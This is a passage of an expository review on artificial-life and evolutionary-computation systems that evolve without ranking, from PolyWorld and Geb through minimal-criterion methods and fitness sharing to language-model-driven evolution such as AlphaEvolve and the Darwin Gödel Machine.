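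### One agent's life in PolyWorld

Larry Yaeger built PolyWorld partly to find out whether complex survival strategies could evolve without anyone programming them. Yaeger (1994), in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior*, describes a flat world where food grows and up to a few hundred agents live. An agent's life goes as follows:

1. Two agents overlap while both are activating their mating behaviour. The software recombines their genes, mutates the result and builds a child from it.
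2. The child's genes set its size, strength, top speed and maximum life span. They also set the general layout of its neural network, such as the number of groups of neurons and how densely they connect, but not each connection.
3. The software draws the world from the agent's viewpoint and feeds the colours of the pixels into the network. The agent has no built-in knowledge of what the colours mean. It can learn during its life, because connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger, a process called Hebbian learning.
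4. The network's outputs control seven behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving forward, turning, adjusting the field of view and changing the brightness of part of the body.
5. Every action costs energy, and so does neural activity. Size and strength help an agent in fights but make it use energy faster.
6. The agent dies when it runs out of energy, loses a fight or reaches the end of its life span. Its body turns into food, so agents can live by killing and eating each other.

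In Yaeger's larger simulations, agents lived for about 500 time steps on average and had their first offspring after about 100. An agent's success depended on the other agents, which ate the same food, could attack it, and had to be willing to mate with it. Yaeger points out that even the fittest agent passes on no genes if it never finds a mate.

### From a score to self-sustaining births

Agents with random genes may not eat and mate enough to replace themselves, so Yaeger used a genetic algorithm to keep the population going. When deaths reduced the population below a minimum he had set, the software created a new agent, either with random genes or by crossing two agents from a table of the highest scorers. Occasionally it brought back the best agent so far, unchanged. The score rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full life span and having energy left at death, and Yaeger could adjust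 the weight of each.

The software creates agents only when there are too few, so the score loses influence as births become more common. Yaeger calls a population successful if, after some point, the software no longer needs to create agents for it. From then on, he writes, "there is no fitness function except survival". Some populations sustained themselves from the start, so the software never used the score, while others never became self-sustaining.

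The score can still have lasting effects, because the self-sustaining population starts with genes that were selected using it. If agents in that population move a lot, for example, this may be partly because the score rewarded movement.

Pichler (2009), in *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, similarly thinks it is hard to tell whether the three main strategies that Yaeger reported, which were simple, evolved gradually or were already present in the first agents and merely spread. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead while constantly trying to eat and mate, which required hardly any neural processing. "Indolent cannibals" stayed near where they were born, and killed and ate each other. "Edge runners" ran along the border of the world, where they found mates and the bodies of other edge runners, so their strategy worked best when it was common.

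In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* (2000), Channon and Damper suspect that learning, not genetic evolution, produced most of PolyWorld's results. They suggest that the same behaviours might appear if random parameters specified every newborn agent's network.

### Replaying a run without selection

Yaeger and his colleagues later developed a control that removes natural selection from PolyWorld and leaves most other things the same. *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (Yaeger, 2010) describes pairs of runs, each with a normal run in which agents mate and die as a result of their behaviour. In the control run, agents cannot mate or die on their own. Instead, the software picks two parents at random whenever a birth occurred in the normal run, and kills a random agent whenever a death occurred.

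The two runs therefore have the same numbers of births and deaths and similar amounts of genetic variation. But in the control, an agent that feeds well or avoids fights is no more likely to have offspring than one that does neither. If a trait changes in the same way in both runs, chance alone could explain it. If it changes more in the normal run, selection favoured either the trait itself or something that tends to accompany it.

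Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns used this control in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) to study neural complexity. Their measure is high when different parts of a network behave differently but still share information. Yaeger takes the terms "driven" and "passive" from the biologist Daniel McShea in *How Evolution Guides Complexity* (2009). A trend towards complexity is driven if evolution selects for complexity, and passive if complexity increases without such selection. Miconi explains that a passive trend can arise simply because lineages branch out in many directions, which raises the complexity of the most complex ones.

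*Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* reports that selection in PolyWorld increased neural complexity while agents were adapting their behaviour to their world, but stopped doing so once they coped well. In the control runs, behaviour had no effect on reproduction, so any increase in complexity was drift. A rise in complexity during a normal run therefore does not by itself show that complexity was useful.

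The control also helps answer the earlier criticisms. Agents learned in both kinds of run, so learning alone cannot explain why complexity rose more in one than in the other. Pichler doubted that runs of about 10,000 time steps were long enough for natural selection to have a profound effect, but the comparison shows it had some effect. He also notes that these later studies started with hand-designed agents that already approached food and avoided attackers. The studies are therefore better evidence that selection can improve a working agent than that it can produce one from random genes.

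### Geb and the placement of children

Channon's world, Geb, has neither learning nor energy. Channon and Damper left out learning so that any result would have to come from genetic evolution. They also regarded energy in PolyWorld as an obvious implicit fitness function that might dominate selection.

In most runs, Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose opposite edges join. Each square holds at most one organism. Each organism has a neural network that grows according to rules in its genes and receives signals from the networks of nearby organisms. The network controls five actions: trying to reproduce with the organism in front, killing the organism in front, turning left, turning right and moving forward. Organisms do not eat or grow old, and die only when another organism kills them or a newborn takes their place.

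Reproductive success depends heavily on where the software puts a child. The software puts it in the square beyond the mate if that square is empty. Otherwise, the child replaces the mate, unless the mate is fighting.

Suppose organism A faces B, and C stands directly behind B. If A mates with B, the child has no empty square and replaces B. A survives next to its child, while B dies after passing on some of its genes. If B is fighting when A tries to mate, the mating fails and B keeps its place. An organism that constantly tries to mate can thus replace its neighbours with its own children, and one that constantly fights cannot be replaced in this way. The placement rule makes it valuable to combine the two behaviours, even though no score rewards either.

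In typical runs, very simple strategies, such as always moving forward and killing, were the most common for the first ten or twenty thousand time steps. In every run completed when the paper was written, the first species to dominate after this period turned in one direction while trying to mate and kill at the same time. These organisms mated with a victim just before killing it, and the child usually appeared beyond the victim, out of its parent's path. Signals from neighbours of the same species kept them spinning.

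These organisms killed so many others that some space was always empty, which allowed new types to appear. Channon and Damper describe "rebels" that turned to face a spinning organism and held that direction while trying to kill it and mate. One rebel's network took its input from the same signals that the spinning organisms used to keep each other going, so its strategy depended on a species that had evolved during the run.

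The numbers of organisms killing and mating kept shifting after this, suggesting that further species evolved. Channon and Damper could not work out what these species did because the organisms' networks were too complicated. The earlier spinning species appeared in every run, so Geb's rules probably made it a likely outcome, but the rebels' advantage came from the rest of the population. Channon later used Geb to argue that natural selection can produce unbounded evolution.

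### Killing and surviving in Evosphere

In Miconi's Evosphere, creatures fight by hitting each other with their bodies, whereas PolyWorld and Geb have a built-in fighting action. The creatures are made of jointed blocks, like those of Sims, and live on the surface of a small simulated planet. Each starts with the same amount of energy and cannot get more. It loses energy slowly over time, and much faster when another creature's limb strikes it.

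The number of creatures stays constant, so every death leads to a birth. If a blow kills a creature, the software replaces it with a mutated clone of its killer. If a creature runs out of energy without being hit in its last time step, the software replaces it with a child bred from randomly chosen living creatures. A creature can therefore leave more offspring by killing others or by living longer, which gives it more chances to be chosen as a parent.

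The clone was necessary for aggression to evolve. Without it, every living creature would have an equal chance at the opening left by a death, while only the attacker would risk injury. Miconi's experiments confirmed that this shared benefit did not select for aggression.

At first, most blows were accidental. Then creatures evolved limbs that swung back and forth continuously, which let them travel and hit whatever was nearby. To check whether natural selection had spread these limbs, Miconi used the family records to calculate what he calls fitness transmission. He counted the grandchildren of each parent and of each of its children, corrected for the descendants they shared, and measured the correlation between the two counts. If reproduction is pure luck, successful parents do not tend to have successful children, and the correlation is about zero. In Evosphere, the correlation jumped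 at the same time as the number of killings. This method needs no control run, but unlike Yaeger's comparison, it does not test whether selection favoured a particular trait.

Each run tended to end with a single body type, and the winners were usually large creatures that roamed and hit others. Miconi then divided the population into species that could not interbreed, which allowed different strategies to coexist. One species still evolved into roaming killers, but the others became smaller, which made them harder to hit, and reproduced mainly by staying alive. When a species died out, the software split the largest species, which was always the killers, into two. One half remained killers, and the other was forced to adopt the passive strategy.

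### Robots that pass their genomes to neighbours

Physical robots cannot produce new bodies, so their genomes have to move between existing ones. Researchers call this embodied evolution when the robots exchange and select genomes themselves while they operate. A particularly simple version is mEDEA, which Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier introduced in 2010. It works as follows:

1. Each robot uses one genome to control its behaviour, and broadcasts it over a short distance as it moves.
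2. It stores the genomes that it receives from other robots.
3. After a fixed time, it deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it slightly and starts using it.
4. If it has received no genomes, it stays inactive until one arrives.

Each robot draws its next genome at random from those it has stored, without comparing their performance. A genome that makes its robot meet more others enters more of these draws and so tends to leave more descendants. If it reaches several robots, and robot *j* has stored *n*ⱼ different genomes, its expected number of copies is the sum of 1/*n*ⱼ over those robots. For example, a genome that reaches two robots with two stored genomes each and two robots with four each has an expected ½ + ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5 copies. A genome that reaches no other robot disappears, even if its robot avoided obstacles well.

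In mEDEA, a genome spreads more when its robot meets many others, particularly ones that have met few other robots. If robots also have to recharge, a genome that doesn't lead its robot to do so will leave it stranded and reach fewer robots. Survival and movement matter because they affect contact between robots. Bredeche and colleagues later tested mEDEA on twenty small physical robots. Some other robot experiments combine mating with a task that the designer wants done.

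### Tens of thousands of agents

Taylor noted in 2014 that worlds with simulated physics could hold only a couple of hundred creatures, and suspected that small populations limited evolution in virtual worlds generally. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents on a grid with over a million squares in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). Each agent had its own neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters.

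The agents had to collect water, energy and biomass, the material that makes up their bodies. An agent with enough to spare could reproduce alone. The software then placed a child behind it, with some of the parent's resources and a randomly altered copy of the parent's network. Agents lost health if they ran short of a resource, grew old or came under attack. When they died, whatever they carried fell to the ground for others to eat.

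In one set of experiments, the world was a beach with water on one side. Agents without a compass often wandered onto land, could not find their way back and died there. These deaths gradually transferred biomass from the water to the land, depriving the agents still in the water of biomass they needed. In one run, the last agent died after about 185,000 time steps.

Agents with a compass began in much the same way, but some evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass left by dead agents and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and say it has emerged once the free biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. Earlier generations had carried much of this biomass onto land, so no designer had put all of it there as a reward.

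They ran each size of world four times with a compass and four times without.

| Squares per side | Agents at the start | Runs with mining, compass | Extinctions, compass | Extinctions, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

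The researchers also analysed 192 runs in worlds of 512 and 128 squares per side. In the larger world, mining emerged at about six times the rate seen in the smaller one, and populations died out at about one twenty-fifth of the rate. The compass increased the rate at which mining emerged about 35 times. The starting number of agents made little difference, because populations soon grew or shrank to the size the world's resources could support.

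Bejjani and colleagues argue that a large world has a different ecology from many small worlds side by side. To test this, they divided the same total area and number of starting agents among 4 large, 16 medium or 64 small worlds. Mining emerged in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the small ones.

This result may have a simpler explanation. A world of 512 squares per side has the area of sixteen worlds of 128 squares per side, so mining can begin in more places and spread from any of them. If each small world had a 30% chance of developing mining, at least one of sixteen would do so 99.7% of the time. The experiment shows that one large world is better than the same area in separate pieces, but not that evolution works differently at a larger scale.

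Another set of experiments compared agents with and without vision in an ocean world. In worlds of 512 squares per side, vision more than doubled the average population, from about 7,300 to 16,300. Agents with vision spent 26% of their time moving and 53% eating, compared with 42% and 40% for those without. This is good evidence that the agents with vision had evolved to find food by sight.

The evidence for skilled predation is weaker. In the same worlds, agents with vision attacked about a third as often as agents without it, but killed about twice as many agents per attack. In worlds of 128 squares per side, however, the agents without vision killed slightly more per attack. One attack could hit every agent in a three-by-three area, and agents without vision sometimes gathered in dense clusters, so they could kill many agents per attack without skill at choosing targets.

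### What the designers still fix

Programmers influence fitness in these worlds by writing the rules for which creatures live and reproduce. Miconi therefore distinguishes explicit from implicit fitness functions. For example, a rule might let every creature with enough energy produce a child. This is an explicit condition for reproducing, but it does not specify how to get the energy, which depends on the creatures and their world.

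Miconi adds that the implicit function may be fixed and dull. If agents can gain energy only by travelling, the rule amounts to a score for speed. When agents' success depends on one another, as it did for Geb's rebels, the behavior they need can change during a run.

In an early experiment by Sannier and Goodman, which Channon and Damper describe, each individual had a score-like "strength" that rose when it ate and fell over time. It reproduced above one threshold and died below another. Food grew in two areas with opposite seasons, and an area became less productive if individuals ate too much or too little there. Two types evolved: farmers, which stayed in one area, and nomads, which travelled between the areas to arrive in summer. Farmers could survive without nomads, but nomads needed farmers to keep the areas productive while the nomads were away. The designers chose the thresholds,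 but the nomads' success also depended on what the farmers did.

The designers of all these worlds made choices that strongly influenced what evolved.

| World | Costs and limits | Possible actions | How a new individual arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyWorld | Energy cost of each action and of neural activity | Seven built-in behaviours | Two overlapping agents both activate mating |
| Geb | One organism per square | Five built-in actions | One organism mates with whichever is in front of it |
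| Evosphere | Energy lost over time and through blows | Any movement the joints allow | A death leads to a clone of the killer or a child of random parents |
| mEDEA | Broadcast range and time between changes of genome | Whatever the robot's hardware allows | A robot adopts a random genome from those it received |
| Grid world of Bejjani and colleagues | Cost of actions, damage from attacks, supply of resources | Nine built-in actions | An agent with enough resources reproduces alone |

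A designer's choice of energy and damage settings can change which behaviour evolves. According to Pichler, cannibals evolved in PolyWorld because the settings made offspring a free source of energy. He saw the same behaviour in his own system when a programming error had this effect. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from an attack, so that a single attack no longer killed, agents attacked less often and populations grew larger. The designer's settings determined whether violence was worthwhile in both worlds, even though the agents determined who reproduced.

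The list of actions is a firmer limit on what can evolve. PolyWorld's agents can evolve new ways of combining eating, fighting and the other behaviours, but Taylor points out that they cannot evolve a new kind of interaction. Channon and Damper reached the same conclusion about Geb, and recommended worlds in which an organism's actions arise from a body that can evolve. Evosphere partly does this, because a creature can strike with any limb it evolves. But Miconi decided that physical contact would cause damage, and his creatures could not evolve a way to feed.

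Taylor also criticized earlier worlds for not making organisms gather the materials to build their offspring. The grid world of Bejjani and colleagues partly addresses this criticism, because an agent has to collect the biomass for its child. However, the software assembles the child, and mutations cannot change how.

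## Rules between ranking and free reproduction

The designers of virtual ecologies stopped ranking their agents and let feeding, fighting and mating determine which ones reproduced. Other researchers keep a test they chose but loosen the ranking. Some let every candidate that passes reproduce, and others give more credit for rare abilities. Such a rule can change whether a candidate's success depends on the other candidates, what turns that success into copies, or whether evolved traits can alter either of these.

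### Elimination without comparison

Mattiussi and Floreano start from two of Darwin's examples of the struggle for existence. Two dogs in a famine compete for the same food. A plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, and its survival does not depend on how well the plant beside it copes. Mattiussi and Floreano call an event a selection event if it compares individuals, and an elimination event if it tests each individual against an absolute standard. An ordinary fitness function can represent only selection events, because it ranks all the candidates.

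Suppose an engineer wants an amplifier that costs at most 0.25 and has a gain of at least 0.5, in suitable units. A ranking algorithm might score each design by gain minus cost and keep the best two of four. An elimination algorithm keeps every design that meets both limits.

| Design | Cost | Gain | Gain minus cost | Survives ranking | Survives elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | No | Yes |
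| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.36 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | Yes | No |

Ranking keeps D, which is too expensive, and discards A and C, which meet the specification. The engineer could give cost more weight, but would then have to decide how much gain a unit of cost is worth, which elimination doesn't require. If a fifth design scored 0.80, ranking would keep it and discard D, whereas elimination would treat the first four as before. If all four designs were too expensive, ranking would still keep two, but elimination would leave none.

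Mattiussi and Floreano used the same two limits in a small demonstration. They started with 100 random designs and limits loose enough for all of them to pass, then tightened the limits over seven rounds. In each round, every design produced three offspring and stayed in the population until it reached an age limit. Ignoring the age limit, the population multiplies by 4*v* in each round, where *v* is the share of designs that pass. For example, 100 designs become 200 if half pass, or 40 if a tenth pass. When more than 1,000 pass, the program removes the excess at random.

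Mattiussi and Floreano consider it an advantage that the population can die out. A ranking always has a winner, so an ordinary algorithm returns its best candidate even if that candidate is useless. An engineer who sees repeated extinction learns that the goal is unrealistic or that something is wrong with the algorithm, for example in how it produces variation.

They also used the surviving designs to decide how to tighten the limits further. Tightening the cost limit slightly would have removed more than four times as many designs as tightening the gain limit by the same amount. They therefore tightened the gain limit by about 0.10 and the cost limit by only about 0.02, so that the two changes would add about the same difficulty.

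Elimination alone does not give the candidates control. An amplifier passes or fails regardless of the other amplifiers, the software copies the designs, and no design can evolve a way to change the limits. However, candidates compete for places only once the population reaches its maximum size. Robots in a shared arena can also affect one another's survival, because crowding may make it harder to stay within the limits. But Mattiussi and Floreano think only completely autonomous individuals could generate all the conditions for their own survival.

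### Chromaria and its planting rule

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail condition for reproducing, with no ranking among those that pass. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, trace the idea to novelty search, a method that rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Novelty search worked well for robots in a closed maze, but when the robots could leave, it explored the many ways of wandering outside instead of solving the maze. In 2010, Lehman and Stanley therefore made staying inside the maze a condition for reproducing.

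Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, built a world called Chromaria around such a criterion. Its creatures are coloured shapes that look for a place to plant themselves:

1. A creature's genes encode two networks. One draws its body, and the other controls its movement using 100 colour sensors and a compass.
2. The creature starts at the centre of the world and decides where to plant itself. It has only one attempt.
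3. The program compares the proportions of eight colours in the creature's body and in the area under its sensors. If they differ by no more than 12.5%, the creature stays there permanently. Otherwise, the program removes it.
4. A creature that has planted itself joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which take turns to have a child. When the queue is full, each newcomer displaces the oldest parent.

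At first, creatures can match only the coloured borders of the world or its white background. Later creatures can also plant themselves on the bodies of earlier ones, so a new colour pattern creates places for other new patterns. Soros and Stanley compare this to giraffes, which could not have evolved before there were trees.

The parents take equal turns, but some types still leave more descendants than others. Suppose two types each have 50 parents in the queue, and 60% of the first type's children plant themselves successfully, compared with 30% of the second's. After one round, the first type has 30 new parents and the second has 15. Natural selection therefore favours creatures whose children are good at finding a place, although the program never compares the creatures.

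To test whether creatures need to create places for each other, Soros and Stanley ran a version in which creatures could not sense one another and so could match only the original colours. The researchers ran each version five times from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The populations spread and diversified in every normal run but in none of the control runs. In one of the two worlds, mostly black creatures, which were absent at the start, tended to form a ring around the centre.

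The creatures' paths also varied more widely in the normal runs than in the control runs. The average variance in position was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the control runs from one starting creature, and 1,579 and 625 from the other. Part of this difference results from the experiment's design, because creatures that can match only the original colours have fewer places to go. The new colours are better evidence that the creatures created opportunities for each other.

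Soros, Cheney and Stanley then varied how closely a creature had to match its surroundings. They ran 50 populations for 350,000 reproductions each, including ten in which every creature had a child regardless of what it did. They divided the possible body colours into 216 categories and counted how many each population ever used. They also counted the separate clusters of colours among the parents at any one time.

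| Match required | Runs | Colour categories used | Average number of clusters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 | Little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 | Continued change, more complex bodies |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.6 | Widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | 12.2 | Creatures stopped planting themselves |

With no criterion, mutations that destroyed the ability to plant carried no penalty, and crashing into walls became common. Yet these populations had the most diverse colours, so diversity alone is a poor sign of interesting evolution. In the runs with a criterion, the success rate of planting about doubled.

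Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution requires a minimal criterion, but their control removed selection altogether. The comparison therefore shows only that an ability can decay when nothing selects for it, not that a minimal criterion works better than ranking or competition for food.

In Chromaria, a creature's success depends on the others, because their bodies form part of the ground it must match. Evolved colours can also create new ways to pass this test, whereas no creature in Sims's contest for a block could create new ways to win. But no creature in Chromaria can change the matching rule or the way the program makes children.

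### Mazes that must be solvable

In Chromaria, one population provides both the creatures and their surroundings. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) instead evolved mazes and maze solvers as separate populations. A solver, controlled by a neural network, may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one solver solves it.

Unlike novelty search, the method needs no measure of how unusual a behaviour is and no archive of past behaviours. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful paths through them, and the mazes became more complex. An impossible maze leaves no offspring, so the mazes, unlike Hillis's parasites, cannot spread while defeating all the solvers.

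Solvers gain no reproductive advantage by exceeding the criterion. One that takes the shortest route is as eligible to reproduce as one that barely finds the exit, and one that solves ten mazes is as eligible as one that solves a single maze. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) notes that nothing therefore drives solvers to improve within a given maze. Gregor and Besse (2021), in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, find that the system behaves somewhat like a random walk through solvable mazes, and would prefer stronger selection.

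Their criticism also affects how to interpret the mazes' growing complexity. The criterion doesn't favour complex mazes over simple ones, so complexity may have increased passively, as lineages drifted away from simpler mazes. A control with random reproduction, like Yaeger's, could help test this, but it would have to exclude unsolvable mazes.

As in other forms of coevolution, each population's success depends on the other, and the software copies the individuals. A new maze changes which solvers can pass, but neither population can change the criterion for passing.

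### Sharing the credit for a solved problem

Designers can also keep a score but make it worth less when many candidates earn it in the same way. This is called fitness sharing. In explicit sharing, the designer defines a measure of similarity, and candidates that are similar enough have to share their scores. In implicit sharing, candidates share the credit for each problem with everyone else who solves it, however different they are. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, compare this to birds and bats that compete for the same nesting sites. They use the following formula for the fitness of a candidate θ:

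*F*(θ) = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ(θ) / (*z*ⱼ + ε)

Here *s*ⱼ(θ) is the candidate's score on problem *j*, *z*ⱼ is the sum of the population's scores on that problem, and *c*ⱼ is the total credit available for it. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when no candidate has solved the problem.

Suppose that each of three problems is worth 1 point. Candidates A, B and C all solve problems 1 and 2, and D solves only problem 3. Under an ordinary score, A, B and C get 2 points each and D gets 1. With sharing, the candidates that solve a problem split its point equally, so A, B and C get about 0.67 each and D still gets 1. D now ranks first, although it solves fewer problems.

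D's advantage shrinks as candidates like it become more common. In a population of four candidates like A and two like D, each candidate gets half a point. Whether a population settles at this balance depends on the selection rule, as it did for hawks and doves.

Abrantes and colleagues, who work at the company Sakana AI, built this formula into M2N2, a method for merging neural networks. Merging combines the parameters of existing models without further gradient training, and it works best when the models have different strengths. M2N2 keeps an archive of models and repeats these steps:

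1. It chooses the first parent according to its shared fitness.
2. It chooses the second parent by an "attraction" score, which counts only the problems on which the second does better than the first. Problems that few models solve count for more. If A is the first parent in the example above, B and C have an attraction of 0 and D has an attraction of 1.
3. It cuts both lists of parameters at the same random point. It blends the parents in one proportion before the cut and in the reverse proportion after it, for instance 80% A and 20% D, then 20% A and 80% D.
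4. The child enters the archive if it outperforms the worst model there.

In one experiment, researchers evolved small networks to recognize handwritten digits, starting from random parameters. M2N2 was more accurate than the other merging methods they tested. It performed about as well as CMA-ES, an established evolution strategy, but ten runs took about one hour, compared with fifteen hours for CMA-ES. An ordinary genetic algorithm with recombination improved quickly at first, then lost its diversity and settled on a worse solution. When the researchers weakened the competition for credit in M2N2, it also settled earlier and on worse solutions, which is good evidence that this competition caused much of the benefit.

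Another comparison method, MAP-Elites, reserved places for models with different levels of accuracy on odd and even digits, so it had to keep some that were bad at both. Sharing avoids this because a model gets credit only for correct answers. Sharing also does not require the designer to decide which differences matter. The researchers also used M2N2 to merge specialized language models and image generators, and report that the merged models kept important abilities that the score did not measure.

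Fitness sharing makes a model's success depend on the other models, even though the program tests each one alone. The designer's program still controls reproduction. It divides points among the models, whereas the farmers and nomads in Sannier and Goodman's world used up a resource when they ate food. The designer could stop the sharing by changing one line of code.

### Robots that collect credits and meet

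In mEDEA, robots pass on genomes when they meet, and each robot chooses its next genome at random from those it has received. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, added tasks to this system and called the result MONEE. When a robot's current genome reaches the end of its fixed lifetime, the robot stops and becomes an "egg", which receives genomes from active robots that pass nearby. Each genome arrives with a record of the credits its robot has earned by performing tasks. The egg ranks the genomes by credits and picks one, with better chances for higher ranks. It then mutates this genome and starts to use it. A parent keeps its credits when it reproduces.

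A genome's success depends on how many eggs it reaches and how it ranks in each. Suppose every egg receives three genomes and picks the first-, second- and third-ranked with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A genome that reaches six eggs but ranks last in each can expect 6 × 1/6 = 1 copy. A genome that reaches only two eggs but ranks first in both can also expect one copy. Under mEDEA's random choice, the first genome could expect two copies and the second only two thirds of a copy.

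The researchers simulated 100 small wheeled robots in an arena with obstacles and green and red pucks. Collecting each colour was a separate task. To stop robots from concentrating on the easier one, each egg gave more weight to credits that were scarce among the genomes it had received. If those genomes had 30 green credits and 10 red ones in total, a red credit would count three times as much as a green one. This resembles fitness sharing, but it is meant to get all the tasks done.

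The robots learned to collect pucks without becoming worse at spreading their genomes, and they needed the weighting to divide their effort fairly between the colours. But collecting pucks and spreading genomes were easy to combine in this experiment, because driving around helps a robot both find pucks and reach eggs.

In MONEE, the designers fixed what earns credits and how an egg ranks robots when choosing a genome, but a robot's movements determine which eggs consider its genome. An evolved trait can therefore increase copying without earning any credits, which is impossible in an algorithm that ranks the whole population.

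Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, examined the harder case where performing the task makes a robot less likely to survive. According to *Understanding Env. Influence in an Open-Ended Evolutionary Algorithm*, selection for the task was stronger than selection by the environment in this case. The egg example suggests how this can happen. If a risky behaviour halves the number of eggs a genome reaches but moves it from last place to first, its expected number of copies still rises by half. If the chances for first and last place were closer to equal, the same behaviour would reduce the number of copies, so the designer's ranking rule affects how much danger the robots evolve to accept.

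## Language models that write the variants and judge them

The designers of Chromaria and MONEE changed how candidates qualify to reproduce but kept random mutation. Since 2022, other researchers have used language models to write the mutations. A language model can also decide which candidates survive, but in most of these systems it only writes the new candidates, and an ordinary program scores them. This makes the variation more intelligent without changing what controls selection.

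### Programs rewritten by a model

In 2022, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced Evolution through Large Models, in which a language model trained on code mutates programs. They used it to evolve programs that build simulated walking robots. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits this work as the first to show that evolution with such mutations can solve tasks unlike those in the model's training data. FunSearch (2023) searched for programs that lead to mathematical discoveries. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists FunSearch among the systems that established the standard loop, in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator tests them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the loop to larger programs with several parts.

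A user gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to code for computing on encrypted data, describes a cycle with these steps:

1. The system samples programs from its database and a prompt from a pool of prompts.
2. A language model reads them and writes a modified program.
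3. The system compiles this child, and the evaluator runs and scores it.
4. The system ranks the children and stores only the best of the correct ones, which can then become parents.

The database may consist of several separate populations. It may also use MAP-Elites to reserve places for different kinds of program, such as short and long ones. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, AlphaEvolve does not train the language model on the problem. The model that mutates the programs therefore stays the same as they evolve.

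*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices of 54 sizes, matching the best known method for 38 and beating it for 14. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 7 × 7 = 49 required by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. In 2026, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* used a system built on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to study how many ones can fit into a grid of zeros and ones without forming a forbidden pattern.

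The evaluator can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They faced Toffoli's problem of the camera, since they had to work out what to reward along the way. A model that writes better variants does not remove this problem and may make it more pressing, because a better search finds the gaps in a score sooner.

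### Mutation with knowledge of the goal

When biologists call mutation random, they mean that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Bit flips in a genetic algorithm are random in this sense, but a language model's edits are not, because the model has learned from human code which changes tend to work, and the prompt usually asks it for an improvement. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of an edit that replaced a 14-sided polygon with two concentric heptagons. Random single-character changes would almost never produce a working version of that edit.

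Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 iterations, but the line of descent from the starting program to the best one had a median of only six steps in mathematics and four in programming. In one Avida population, the line of descent leading to EQU had 111 steps. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a few large, informed edits can clearly replace a long series of small random ones.

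Directed variation is still wasteful. The most common edits only adjusted numbers in the program, although edits that changed the algorithm's structure, made it more efficient or added an outside library were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run.

Selection also produces gains that the model's knowledge alone does not. Ai and colleagues used their evolutionary system, EvoTrias, to improve a solver in OR-Tools, an optimization library of about 680,000 lines. After 50 iterations, the solver scored 13.2% better than the original on 300 problems. The improvement was 4.6% when the same coding agent refined its own changes for 50 rounds without the evolutionary system.

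When a language model writes the variants, the designer's goal shapes them before they are scored, whereas with random mutation the goal affects evolution only through selection. These systems are therefore further from natural evolution than classical genetic algorithms, even though they produce more novelty.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that systems like Evolution through Large Models do not let an agent rewrite the mechanism that improves it. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a theoretical agent that could do this, the Gödel machine, which changes its own code once it has proved the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests.

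Each candidate in their system is a coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model and gives it tools for running commands and editing files. The language model itself is frozen, and the agent's code evolves as follows:

1. The system samples a parent from an archive, which at first contains one simple agent.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and records of its failures, and proposes one improvement.
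3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive permanently.

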